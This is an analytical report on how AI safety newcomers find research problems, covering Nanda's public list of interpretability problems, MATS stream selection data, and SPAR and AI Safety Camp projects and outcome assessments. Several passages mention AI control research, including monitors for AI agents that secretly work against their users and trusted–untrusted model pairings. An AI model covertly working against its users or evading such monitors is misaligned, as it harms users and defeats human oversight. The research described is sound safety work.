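# Mentor-posted project lists in MATS, SPAR and AI Safety Camp: how newcomers to AI safety are given research problems

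## How newcomers find a problem, and what became of one public idea list

AI safety research tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals nobody intended. Many people who want to enter the field have no doctoral supervisor to give them a first project. They can find one on a public idea list, which is a published set of research ideas that anyone may take up but that comes with no supervision. They can also apply for a project on a mentor-posted list, where the mentors supervise the people they accept.

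Three programs use mentor-posted lists. Applicants to MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which began in late 2021, choose a stream, meaning one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Applicants to SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research), which began in 2023, choose among projects that mentors have described in advance. AI Safety Camp, first held in 2018, builds a team around each project lead's proposal.

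Newcomers need such lists because picking a good problem takes research taste, and they have little of it yet. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor who wrote about research taste at length in 2025, uses the term broadly to mean the judgment that guides open-ended research decisions. These decisions include which problem to take, which experiment will tell two explanations apart, whether an odd result is a clue or noise, which of several messy findings to present as the main result, and when to stop.

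Nanda thinks that people mostly learn research taste, though talent helps, and that they learn some parts of it far more slowly than others. He compares the process to training a neural network, which starts out poor and improves with examples. Researchers often find out within hours or days that an experiment was clumsy, so a beginner soon collects plenty of examples. It can take months to find out whether a problem was worth choosing. Someone whose projects last four months gets feedback on three choices of problem a year, and luck and clumsy execution make that feedback harder to interpret.

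In Nanda's experience, people become convinced of their ideas well before the ideas become good. He therefore tells beginners not to worry much about problem choice at first, and instead to get a problem from a mentor or extend a published paper in some small way. A public list is another source of problems.

### The 200 problems

Enough records exist to trace what became of one public list, Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which began to appear as a series of forum posts in December 2022. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's internal numbers to try to work out what procedure it has learned, much as an engineer might recover a program's source code from the compiled version. The series has nine categories, ranging from toy language models of one to four layers to image models and systems that learn by trial and error.

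Each post opens with Nanda's reasons for caring about the area, then gives practical tips and reading, and then lists the problems. He stars the ones that excite him most and says the stars reflect his own taste. He also uses letters to show his guess at each problem's difficulty. A beginner could do an A problem in a few days to two weeks after some preparation. A B problem takes several weeks, a C problem could fill an internship of two or three months, and a D problem is an ambitious rough idea that the reader would have to scope out before starting.

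Nanda wrote mainly for people new to the field and picked problems he thought they could most easily make progress on. He left out most of the vaguer directions, including some he considered important, so the list is weak evidence that the problems on it matter more than those left off. He also warned readers that he had little capacity to mentor them and suggested they write to more junior researchers, such as PhD students.

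The entries are short. Jay Bailey, a reader who wanted to see them all in one place and sort them by difficulty, put them in a table and announced it in *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*. One row of the table, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, reads in full: "Interpreting memorisation. Sometimes GPT knows phone numbers. How?" GPT is OpenAI's family of language models, and the problem's difficulty grade is C. Bailey urges readers to go back to the original posts, which often have more context. A newcomer who takes this problem is given the question but must still decide which model to study, which phone numbers to try and what would count as an explanation, and these decisions may also require taste.

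Newcomers still have to choose among the list's 200 entries. In his *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, which he wrote for a weekend hackathon, Nanda sends beginners to the list and tells them not to get "paralysed by choice". He advises them to skim it, pick whatever jumps out, and expect to make some progress on an A-rated problem and perhaps on a B-rated one.

### What the 14% figure counts

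A tally of the list's uptake comes from *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), a prediction market on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. When the market opened on July 20, 2023, 12 problems had recorded work. At the start of 2025, its creator counted 29 of the 200 and settled the market at 14%.

The word "solved" in the market's title is misleading. Under the rules, a problem counted if Bailey's table, or a second version of it on the document service Coda, had anything in the column for existing work. Bailey intended that column for completed posts, papers and other documents, but contributors also listed unfinished work and work that might not address the problem. The entry for continuing a sequence such as "Monday, Tuesday" includes a preliminary project from a hackathon. The entry for modular subtraction has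 what its contributor believes is a partial solution, and the entry for a problem about training one network on several tasks lists a paper that "may tackle" it. The 14% figure therefore probably overstates how many problems people solved.

The count of problems that people worked on may well be too low. Bailey relied on readers to report new work in comments, so unreported work is missing. The spreadsheet and Coda versions had also come to differ. The market's creator found 28 entries in the spreadsheet and a 29th only on Coda. The spreadsheet, in turn, lists a post on continuing sequences and a paper that extended the work, while the Coda version has only the hackathon project, whose author hoped to polish it later.

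The total number of problems is also debatable. The Coda version, titled *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has 339 rows because it splits some problems into several parts. Twenty-nine out of 339 is about 9%. The count of 29 is itself uncertain, so the difference between 9% and 14% hardly matters. On either figure, most entries had nothing recorded for them after two years.

At least four of the seven "beginner problems" about small networks trained on tasks like sorting a list have some work listed in the column for completed documents, but none of the 23 problems on toy language models does. Nanda more or less predicted this in his hackathon guide. He told participants that the algorithmic tasks were the most likely to reach a satisfying end, because the right answer is known in advance, and that they shouldn't expect to finish anything on toy language models. Because the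 column is for completed documents, it favors problems that people can finish.

The figure also doesn't measure how many people the list helped. Nanda told readers that a failed project was still a big win if it taught them something. A person could spend a month on an entry, learn a great deal, publish nothing and leave the cell blank. Some people in the field had the impression that newcomers very often took projects from the list, mainly to build skills, which would fit with a mostly empty table. The figure could also overstate the list's influence, because someone whose work fills a cell may not have got the question from the list.

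### How lists age

In July 2024, 19 months after the first post, Nanda added a notice at the top of the series saying that it was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. He gave the example that it lacked sparse autoencoders, a technique that splits a network's internal activity into many separate components in the hope that people can interpret each one.

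At least five people still put their names in Bailey's spreadsheet after the date of that notice, two of them as late as April and May 2025. One of those two chose five-digit addition and subtraction, for which the spreadsheet already had a link to an explanation of how a network does addition. The notice was separate from the spreadsheet, so a newcomer who started from the spreadsheet could easily miss it.

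Revising the list promptly would not have kept it current for long. Nanda could have rewritten it around sparse autoencoders in July 2024, but by September 2025 he thought the field was at the tail end of a fad for incremental work on them, including some of his own papers. He still saw good uses for them as a tool within larger projects. He also observed that newcomers often work on older topics that he no longer considers productive. This is understandable, because they are catching up on the literature and can't easily tell from a paper that it was part of a fad.

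By then Nanda had also given up the aim behind much of the list. Many of the 2022 entries ask the reader to reverse engineer some part of a network, and he used to be excited about doing this for whole models. In 2025 he judged the dream of completely reverse engineering a model to be more or less doomed. He had come to think networks have some high-level structure that people can understand, plus very many minor rules of thumb that can't be usefully cataloged. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described his team's move to work it can test on today's models, using tasks that stand in for important safety problems.

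An outdated list of problems matters little for a first exercise of a few days. Nanda advises newcomers to ignore novelty and fads altogether at that stage, and working out how a small network sorts a list is as good practice now as it was in 2022. The list's age matters much more to someone who hopes to contribute a result, or to impress a future employer with one.

In 2022 the researcher Richard Ngo published 26 ideas for conceptual research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. *A Retrospective of Richard Ngo's 2022 List of Conceptual Alignment Research Projects* (2026) reviews each one. Most of the empirical projects have since been done, most of the conceptual ones remain open, and a slight majority of the list still seems relevant. A few had arguably been done before Ngo listed them, including one explored in a 2020 paper. The retrospective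 ranks a paper on whether training inclines networks toward large-scale goals and the pursuit of power as arguably the most valuable idea still open, yet apparently nobody has taken it up in four years. This is one person's quick assessment, but it suggests that publishing a good idea is not enough to get somebody to work on it.

### The case for public lists

Public lists are free to read and have no admissions process. Researchers also lose little by publishing them, since they tend to have more ideas than time to pursue them. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gave that surplus as a reason for its 2024 collection of 78 research ideas, edited by Moritz von Knebel and Markus Anderljung. In 2025, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may have bad goals, released a batch of rough proposals. The bar for inclusion was low, but at least one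 Redwood researcher had to be excited about each proposal. This tells beginners that an experienced person would like to see the answer, which they would find hard to learn alone.

A list can also pool the judgment of many people and so cover more ground than a single mentor could. *100+ concrete projects and open problems in evals* is a 2025 list about evaluations, the tests that measure what AI systems can do and how they behave. Its compilers spent four months gathering suggestions from more than 20 experts at research nonprofits, government institutes, AI companies and universities. They left the document open to comments and contributions so that it could be updated after publication. Under the announcement, a reader pointed out that many of the projects might qualify for a funding call that was then open.

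One beginner wrote in 2022 that Ngo's list and another by Nanda had given them a much clearer idea of which projects would test their fit for research and might also be of some value. They asked for more lists to help people who had not yet had the chance to develop research taste. This is a single testimonial from someone who was already keen, and no one seems to have tracked what the readers of any public list went on to do.

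Of the advantages of a public list, the chance to revise it most often goes unused. Nanda hoped to write a second version of the 200 problems, but newer lists came largely from other people. In 2024 the interpretability team at Apollo Research, another safety nonprofit, published its own project ideas, partly because his had become dated. In 2025 *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper by about 30 researchers from 18 organizations, reviewed the field's unsolved questions. It happens to share its title with the Coda table. By October of that year there were enough lists in AI safety that someone had compiled a directory of them. A newcomer now has to judge which list is current and whose opinion to trust, which also takes some taste.

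## MATS: applicants choose a mentor's stream

In MATS, the people who describe the research also supervise it, so a newcomer who gets in doesn't have to work out whose list is still current. Fellows do research full time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. For the cohort that begins in January 2027, MATS is offering fellows $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a budget for computing. This costs far more than publishing a list. When MATS was raising money for its 2026 programs, its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800.

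### From application to offer

MATS sorts its streams into seven tracks, including Empirical (experiments on AI models), Theory, and Policy & Governance. Selection for the January 2027 cohort had three stages. In the first, which closed on September 6, applicants chose one or more tracks, described their background, wrote two answers of about 200 to 600 words, named two references and took a 20-minute reasoning test.

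Empirical track applicants who passed then took central tests of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Those who did well enough chose and ranked streams. Applicants to the other tracks went straight to choosing streams. MATS doesn't limit how many streams an applicant can choose, and it compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. Each stream has its own questions, which usually call for short answers, though some mentors ask for a research proposal.

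In the last stage, mentors review the applications to their own streams. Many interview applicants or set them a task before ranking the ones they would like to work with. MATS combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own to decide on offers, which it planned to send by mid-November.

MATS's central tests for applicants are recent. In 2025, people applied to each stream separately and the streams had no standard way of evaluating applicants, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*.

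### Who picks the problem

A stream's description on the MATS website usually covers the research area, how often the mentor meets fellows, what skills the mentor wants and how the project will be chosen. Some descriptions are blunt, such as one from a biosecurity mentor who writes "I will not debug code" and offers two half-hour meetings a week.

Most stream descriptions don't include a specific problem. Applicants choose a mentor and an agenda, then usually settle on a problem with the mentor in the first weeks of the program. Pranjal Garg, who has applied to several AI safety fellowships and collected the listings of four, calls such projects "more like a bet than a menu" in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026). Applicants can at least see which areas senior researchers are betting on.

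Fellows have much more choice in some streams than in others. One stream builds monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users, and its mentor puts every fellow on the same project. Fellows in a cybersecurity stream are given a direction and choose how to pursue it. The biosecurity mentor who won't debug code lets fellows propose almost any project in the area, as long as the mentor agrees it is useful and feasible.

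Three streams show the different ways a fellow can find a research problem. One, in MATS's *Summer 2026* listing, is about AI control, which means getting useful work from AI systems safely even if they might be trying to cause harm. By default the mentor proposes several projects and the fellow chooses one, though fellows can also pitch their own. The mentor's proposals work like a very short idea list whose author is available to answer questions. The mentor then spends an hour a week going through the fellow's research log.

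The Anthropic stream pools many mentors behind one application. It begins with a session in which researchers pitch projects, and fellows may pitch too. In the summer 2026 version, which MATS called the "megastream", dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations took part. After the session, fellows have about a week to try projects before they submit their preferences. From the second week each fellow has a project, and whoever pitched it becomes the primary mentor and has the main say on its milestones. Fellows can't learn in a week whether a problem matters, but they can find out that a project is impractical before they commit the summer to it.

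Nanda runs his own selection, and he starts earlier than the other mentors. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 people, followed by a 12-week research phase for about eight of them. In the previous round, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. The exploration phase ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and he chose people for the research phase largely on the results.

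Nanda's applicants therefore have to pick a problem before they get any supervision. He gives them a long list of suggestions, so here a public idea list is part of applying to a mentor's stream. In one earlier cohort, Nanda helped eight to ten of the people who stopped after the exploration phase turn their sprint projects into papers, and five found other MATS mentors.

### Supervision and the extension

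Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. At the Alignment Research Center, which works on mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, two or three hours a week is not uncommon. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager employed by MATS. As MATS described the job in January 2026, research managers help with stalled projects, comment on research plans and can advise on conference submissions or careers. Fellows usually write a research plan partway through and present their work at a symposium at the end.

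Fellows can then apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months with funding. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's earlier work. More than 80% of those who apply get the extension. About three-quarters of all fellows continue into it, and it accounts for roughly 60% of the total time fellows spend in MATS.

The extension matters for research taste because twelve weeks may be too short for fellows to learn whether they chose a good problem. It also means many of the results MATS reports come from 9 to 15 months of paid research.

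### How selective MATS is

The most detailed figures on selection come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a collection of 31 analyses dated May 10. It is very probably an internal MATS document, because it was written to plan MATS's selection for autumn 2026 and draws on application records, mentors' ratings and survey answers that outsiders would not normally have. However, it is unsigned, and MATS does not appear to link to it from its website. Its text contradicts its tables in several places, and the tables are more reliable.

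The table in *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026. MATS used a language model to screen out people who clearly fell short, which left 1,991. It then scored the remaining applications with language models, and 804 people reached the mentors' review. Mentors ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list. Competition has grown quickly. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports 878 applicants for the seventh cohort, in winter 2024–25.

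People who applied to more streams were more likely to have at least one stream rank them. *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* gives the figures for 1,059 people. The last column shows the score MATS used to compare Empirical track applicants, where higher is better.

| Streams applied to | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 219 | 5.5% | 1.29 |
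| 3–5 | 246 | 18.7% | 1.37 |
| 6–10 | 292 | 17.5% | 2.07 |
| 11–15 | 142 | 26.8% | 2.32 |
| 16–20 | 78 | 29.5% | 2.67 |
| More than 20 | 82 | 23.2% | 2.51 |

Strong applicants apply to more streams. People who applied to 16 to 20 streams had an average score about twice as high as those who applied to one or two, so they might have done better however many they chose. According to the unsigned analysis, this explains most of the pattern, and the number of streams matters little after controlling for score.

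Its own numbers don't support that. In its statistical model with both factors on a common scale, the number of streams had a coefficient of 0.28 and the score only 0.19. The table also fits the explanation badly. The chance of a ranking more than triples between the first two rows, though the average score barely changes, and then falls slightly in the third row even though the score jumps.

Applying to more streams could help because an applicant needs only one ranking, so each stream is another chance. But the coefficient doesn't prove that an applicant who adds five streams will do better, since people who apply widely may have broader skills or more determination than the score captures. The bottom row of the percentages also needs care, because the difference between 29.5% and 23.2% represents only a handful of people.

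The 5.5% may also be too low. The table covers 1,059 people, but only 804 reached the mentors, and its percentages work out to the same 189 ranked applicants. The other 250 or so apparently chose streams but were never reviewed by a mentor. If many of them chose only one or two streams, they would lower the 5.5% even though mentors never had the chance to rank them.

### What alumni go on to do

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and published the results that autumn. Seventy-two people answered, 46% of those eligible. Of the respondents, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% through independent research.

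Alumni who had left the field had less reason to answer. The true share of alumni in alignment work would be about 36% if none of the non-respondents were in it, and about 90% if all of them were. It is probably not near either end, but we can't narrow the range much from the survey.

In the survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS. The most common kind of publication, at 45%, was a post on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss much of the field's work, so having published is a lower bar than it may sound. When MATS asked how the program had contributed, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it, and 8% said the program made the publication's quality much higher.

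Among alumni respondents, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same about their peers. The least helpful mentors generally had little time or little mentoring experience. A few alumni reported downsides, including one who found the experience slightly negative overall and came away feeling out of place in the field.

Later figures cover more people. Kidd reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety, and MATS (2026) repeated the figure in June. By August, when it had 631 alumni, MATS was reporting 75% for those who finished before 2026. The two percentages describe different groups, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that anyone left the field. Both figures may be more complete than the survey, since MATS staff said in 2024 that they were looking up where each alumnus worked. MATS doesn't define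 "working in AI safety" alongside either figure.

A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 self-selected respondents. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, breaks down 106 of them by cohort. Its percentages imply that about 64% had published something since MATS and about a third had a paper at a top conference. The latest cohorts had published less, but they had also had less time to do so.

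The survey's employment figures are hard to believe. The table lists all 18 respondents from the most recent group as working at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI) and 94% of the same people as working at an AI safety organization, but the accompanying text gives much lower numbers for safety organizations. Answers about how MATS had helped are more informative, with 32 people naming research or technical skill, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from the credential and the contacts, which a public list of problems could not supply, however good the problems.

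Christopher Clay, an outsider, collected 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and judged cases quickly, partly with AI tools. By this rough estimate, the average fellowship keeps as large a share of its alumni in the field as MATS does. If that is right, the high share of MATS alumni who stay can't be attributed to anything special about its streams.

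### The missing comparison group

These figures don't show what would have happened to the same people without MATS. Fellows already wanted to work in AI safety, and mentors picked them from a large pool. Many also had experience or contacts in the field. Clay found that 15% of the MATS alumni had done another fellowship first, and in the selection records, a reference from an AI safety organization was the type most strongly associated with success. A high share of alumni in the field could therefore result largely from whom MATS admits rather than what it does for them.

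Kidd has argued that the realistic alternative for many fellows is to apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answers their emails. He also said an independent analysis would be better than an internal one. The 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list would be a useful comparison group because mentors ranked them too.

Application data are a poor guide to how well fellows do at MATS. Mentors rate fellows on their knowledge of the research area, how well they carry out research, their knowledge of AI safety and their commitment to MATS's mission. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, information from the applications accounted for 8% of the variation in these ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after. The text gives a figure of under 25% for all three cohorts, which is correct only for the first. Each calculation included only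 55 to 67 fellows, and a model fitted to so few people tends to predict their ratings more accurately than it would those of new applicants. Scores on an automated coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings.

Selection may still matter a lot, because only people who got in have ratings, and MATS had already turned away most of the applicants it expected to do badly. Height is a poor guide to who is best on a professional basketball team for the same reason. The ratings also measure performance during the program, not whether people stay in the field. An applicant's determination to work on AI safety could have little effect on a mentor's rating and still be the main influence on where that person works three years later.

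## SPAR and AI Safety Camp: applicants choose a published project

Applicants to SPAR and AI Safety Camp can read about a particular project before deciding whether to apply for it, whereas MATS applicants mostly choose a mentor first and settle on a problem later. SPAR and AI Safety Camp are both remote and part-time and last about three months, so people can fit them around a job or a degree.

### Who can propose a project

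SPAR usually wants mentors to have at least as much research experience as a late PhD student or a MATS fellow, according to SPAR's *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*. Someone could therefore finish MATS and supervise newcomers in SPAR a few months later. Senior graduate students, academics and staff at AI labs may propose any project in SPAR's areas, which include technical safety, policy, security and biosecurity. Junior graduate students and MATS fellows have to stay close to their existing research. This restriction probably helps, since they have at least had some feedback on their choices in that research.

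AI Safety Camp asks less of its research project leads. For the 2026 edition, they could qualify with a year of a PhD, a research internship at an AI safety organization, or participation in an earlier AI Safety Camp. People who wanted to lead campaigns against harmful AI development needed experience overseeing similar work, or a solid plan for recruiting teammates who had that experience.

Project leads can propose someone else's idea if they cite the source. They must understand the idea they propose and why they want to pursue it. A lead could therefore pick an entry from a public idea list, turn it into a three-month plan and recruit a team for it. The lead, who may never have met the list's author, would then supervise the team.

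AI Safety Camp requires project leads to take an active part in the project and spend at least 10 hours a week on it, while SPAR mentors commit to between 2 and 10 hours. Kairos, which runs SPAR, counted 309 mentees on 80 projects in fall 2025. That is about four per project, so a mentor who commits two hours a week has roughly half an hour for each mentee. Camp leads work more like colleagues, and some are not very senior.

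### How the programs vet proposals

A SPAR proposal must describe work that mentees could do in three months at 5 to 20 hours a week each, with a team small enough for the mentor to supervise. It must also have a clear theory of change, an explanation of how the work would make a catastrophe from advanced AI less likely. SPAR promised newcomers on its 2025 website that it would vet mentors and projects. It told mentors at the time that how rigorous a proposal had to be depended on their experience.

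SPAR probably vets mentors' projects quickly. For spring 2026, SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* gave mentors until December 5 to apply and promised decisions on December 15. SPAR listed more than 130 projects in that round, so it can't have spent long on each unless it started reviewing them well before the deadline.

AI Safety Camp puts more work into improving proposals before applicants see them. Leads for the 2026 edition had to submit a first draft by September 28, 2025, and the camp guaranteed everyone who met the deadline at least one call with an organizer. The organizer whose ideas fit best would then help the lead develop the plan, and past leads and a few other trusted people would comment on it. The camp judged only the refined version, which was due three weeks after the first draft.

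The organizers ask how the project would make the world safer if it succeeded. They check that the plan is well thought out and that a remote team could carry it out in three months, and they suggest that very ambitious leads choose a smaller goal. They consider whether the lead has the skill, time and commitment to follow through, because the people the camp recruits will depend on the lead. They also ask what harm the project could do and how the lead would limit it.

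According to the camp, the most common danger is that a safety project speeds up AI capabilities. For example, a team that learns how to make a model reason more reliably may also learn how to make it more powerful. The organizers reject a project if they think it would help capabilities more than safety. Nobody has to make this check when a reader takes up an entry from a public idea list.

A project can pass all these tests without the organizers thinking it especially promising. In early 2024 one of them described accepting any project with a reasonable plan, a theory of change that made sense under some reasonable assumptions, and no large downside. This organizer thought there was a significant chance that nobody had yet thought of the solution to alignment, and that people would find it only if they could follow their own ideas. The organizer also argued that applicants are adults who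 can judge from the plan whether a project is worth their time. But judging that takes research taste, which newcomers lack.

### How newcomers get onto a project

In both programs, the person responsible for the project chooses the team. SPAR mentors decide what to ask applicants and take as many mentees as they want, or none. SPAR handles the administration and requires regular written reports once the work begins. Up to $30,000 per project is also available by application for computing and other research costs.

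SPAR mentors often want specific skills. SPAR's *Advice for applying* lists data science, economics, technical writing and a particular programming language as examples, and warns that brilliant applicants may fail because their skills don't match the project. Applicants don't need research experience, and SPAR says many successful mentees had none.

Some applications do test judgment. SPAR tells applicants who describe an experiment to explain the reason for it, what data they expect, how they could interpret it and how the result would help AI safety. Nanda counts decisions like these as part of research taste, so a newcomer without it may struggle even to be accepted.

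### Growth and competition at SPAR

SPAR began with student groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford. Its first wave had 18 projects, according to Sett, who wrote an early announcement for the program. Kairos took over with the spring 2025 round, as announced in *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* (agucova, 2024).

SPAR had 46 projects that spring. In the fall it had more than 80, and it expected to accept over 200 mentees. The spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, and SPAR called it the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship to date. In January 2026 SPAR said there would probably not be another round until the fall, and it does not appear to have published a project count for that round.

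Applicants to a program of this size choose from a list almost as long as Nanda's 200 problems, and some projects attract far more of them than others. In fall 2025 the most popular project got 249 applications and the least popular got five. SPAR says high-profile mentors and prestigious organizations usually attract the most people, so part of the gap probably comes from the mentor's name rather than the problem. SPAR now puts a badge on projects with few applications, though places on those can fill up fast once people notice the badge.

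That fall, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got into a project, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. SPAR encourages people to apply to as many as they have time and energy for. Mentors assess each application independently, so sending more should help, but the percentages don't show by how much because people who apply widely may be stronger candidates anyway, as at MATS.

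The increase is also smaller than it would be if every application had the same independent chance of success. If people in the first group sent 1.5 applications on average, their 13% success rate implies a chance of about 9% per application. Someone who sent four would get in about 31% of the time, and someone who sent eight about 52%, but the actual figures for those groups were 20% and 33%.

Perhaps people apply first to the projects that suit them best, so their later applications are less likely to succeed. Mentors may also largely agree about which applicants are strong, so that most of them turn down the same people. It is hard to choose between these explanations because SPAR hasn't published how many people were in each group or how well qualified they were. The number of places would stay the same if everyone applied to twice as many projects.

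### AI Safety Camp's move to less senior leads

AI Safety Camp relied on established mentors to set the projects in its 2022 edition, though one alumnus thought that year might have been unusual. By early 2024 it was running its second edition under a new structure, in which people with some research experience could apply to lead their own projects. The camp no longer had to compete for the time of a few well-known researchers, so it could grow. It had 130 participants on 26 projects in 2024, compared with 32 participants in its fourth edition.

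Less experienced leads might propose worse projects. A 2022 participant who looked at the 2024 projects was surprised that they seemed no worse on average than the earlier ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because the participant looked very briefly, had given the camp €5,000, and compared proposals rather than results.

In comments on an assessment by Holton and Yagudin, one of the camp's organizers acknowledged that some leads are learning as they go and that this can cause problems. The written plans and the 10-hour rule are meant to compensate for the leads' inexperience. The organizers also argue that leading one well-planned project is much easier than being a general research mentor. That seems right, but the lead still has to choose a project worth planning.

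Some leads were newcomers themselves a year earlier. At least six people whom AI Safety Camp listed as ordinary team members in 2025 appear as leads or co-leads in its announcement of the 2026 projects. It is unclear how much research taste they can pass on after a year.

AI Safety Camp nearly closed in 2024 for lack of money but has kept going. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists November 13 to 29, 2026 as the period for joining teams in the next edition.

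### What the 2025 teams produced

One of those six is Ihor Kendiukhov, who in 2025 joined a team of five under Sohaib Imran. The team wanted to know whether larger language models revise their "beliefs" more consistently when they get new evidence. Bayes' theorem specifies how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. The team devised a score for how closely a model follows the theorem and built a dataset to measure it.

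They tested pretrained models from five families, none of which had been through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They compared the scores with each model's size, amount of training data and results on standard benchmarks. Larger and more capable models followed Bayes' theorem more closely.

This project suited the format because the question was narrow enough for a part-time team to answer in three months, and a negative result would also have been interesting. The project's value for safety is less clear. The team says the results have important implications for understanding and governing language models, but doesn't specify them in its summary.

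For 2026, Kendiukhov proposed a project on AI control. Earlier experiments had paired a trusted model with a more capable, untrusted one. Kendiukhov suggested testing whether models arranged in hierarchies or in parallel work better than a single pair as the gap in capability widens. The proposal extends a published paper, as Nanda advises beginners to do.

Results varied widely in the 2025 edition. One team found that punctuation marks play a surprisingly large role in how GPT-2, an older language model, processes text, and submitted a paper to AAAI, a large AI conference. Abram Demski, an established alignment theorist, gave weekly talks and one-to-one sessions to a team of four, which was close to the kind of supervision that MATS offers. Two of the four became co-authors of a paper on his approach.

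A team of 23 studied models that predict series of numbers and reported preliminary results. Another team got stuck training a tool it needed for one experiment on sparse autoencoders, and a second experiment was inconclusive. Members of a campaigning project spent three months handing out flyers in San Francisco. AI Safety Camp says the edition also led to grants and full-time jobs, but it gives no totals.

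### The Arb assessment

Holton and Yagudin published the most detailed study of AI Safety Camp's results in January 2024. They work for Arb Research, a consultancy the camp's organizers paid $10,000. Arb's two directors, one of whom is Yagudin, had both attended the camp, and the organizers count the founding of Arb among their alumni's achievements. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the organizers could comment on the report before publication.

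Arb mainly tried to estimate how many people became AI safety researchers who would not have done so without the camp. It looked up the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions, all held online. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something since, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Some of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field. Excluding them left eight people, or 7.9% of the sample, whose careers had plausibly changed direction after the camp.

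Arb also surveyed participants from every edition, and 24 of the 249 (about 10%) replied. Four respondents said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. That is 17% of respondents, but only 1.6% of all participants if nobody else would have said the same.

Holton settled on 5–10%, with 70% confidence. With about 100 participants a year and a proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000, the cost per new researcher would be $12,000 to $30,000 in the middle estimates, $6,000 under the most optimistic assumptions and $60,000 under the most pessimistic.

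The same budgets come to between $600 and $3,000 per participant, while MATS put the cost of one more fellow at $40,800. Much of the difference is the stipend and housing that MATS provides. AI Safety Camp had no money for stipends when it recruited leads for 2026, though it had let leads apply for $1,500 the year before.

Eight people out of 101 is a small number, and chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Arb also had no comparison group. Holton and Yagudin point out that the participants were already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight might have started publishing anyway. But counting publications misses people who entered the field in other roles. Arb did not try to judge the quality of the research.

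All 101 people attended the camp before it began recruiting less senior leads, so their careers can't show whether newcomers do as well with those leads.

Holton and Yagudin quote the organizers' own list of alumni outcomes, which adds up to 22 jobs, seven internships and at least 13 founders of eight organizations, including two founders of Apollo Research. The list doesn't show how many of these outcomes depended on the camp. An organizer recalled one 2023 participant who regretted joining and thought they could have learned more doing something else.

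Kidd, of MATS, objected that the assessment had left out the benefit to leads, who write the project proposals. He said several MATS alumni credited AI Safety Camp and SPAR with helping them learn to lead research, and he thinks the field is short of people who can do that. If he is right, these programs may help leads as much as applicants.

### What SPAR has published

SPAR has no counterpart to the Arb assessment. Neither SPAR nor Kairos appears to have published any evaluation that follows mentees after the program or compares them with rejected applicants. A single project drew 249 applicants, so SPAR must have plenty of rejected applicants for such a comparison.

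SPAR says that most projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentees among the authors. This would be a good record for a part-time program that takes people with no research experience, but SPAR doesn't give the number of projects or papers. It also says that the conferences NeurIPS and ICML have accepted SPAR research, that *TIME* has covered it, and that mentees have received full-time job offers, but a handful of projects could account for all of these.

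The testimonials on SPAR's website are predictably enthusiastic. One mentee was offered an AI safety role at Google during the program and started just as the program ended. The mentee says the experience "no doubt helped", and it may have, but someone Google wanted to hire within three months of joining SPAR was probably already a strong candidate.

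## Does a mentor's list pass on research taste better than a public list?

The career figures from MATS, SPAR and AI Safety Camp don't measure research taste, so they can't be used to tell whether newcomers picked any up from their mentors. The argument that newcomers do is based mostly on an account of how people learn taste, and Nanda gives the fullest version.

### Nanda's case for mentors

Nanda extends his comparison with neural networks to mentoring. Engineers can train a network on examples labeled with the right answers, or let it learn by trial and error from rewards that arrive later. A researcher working alone learns by trial and error, while one with a mentor can ask which of two problems looks better and get an answer that afternoon. Nanda thinks a mentor's feedback perhaps speeds up the development of taste more than anything else.

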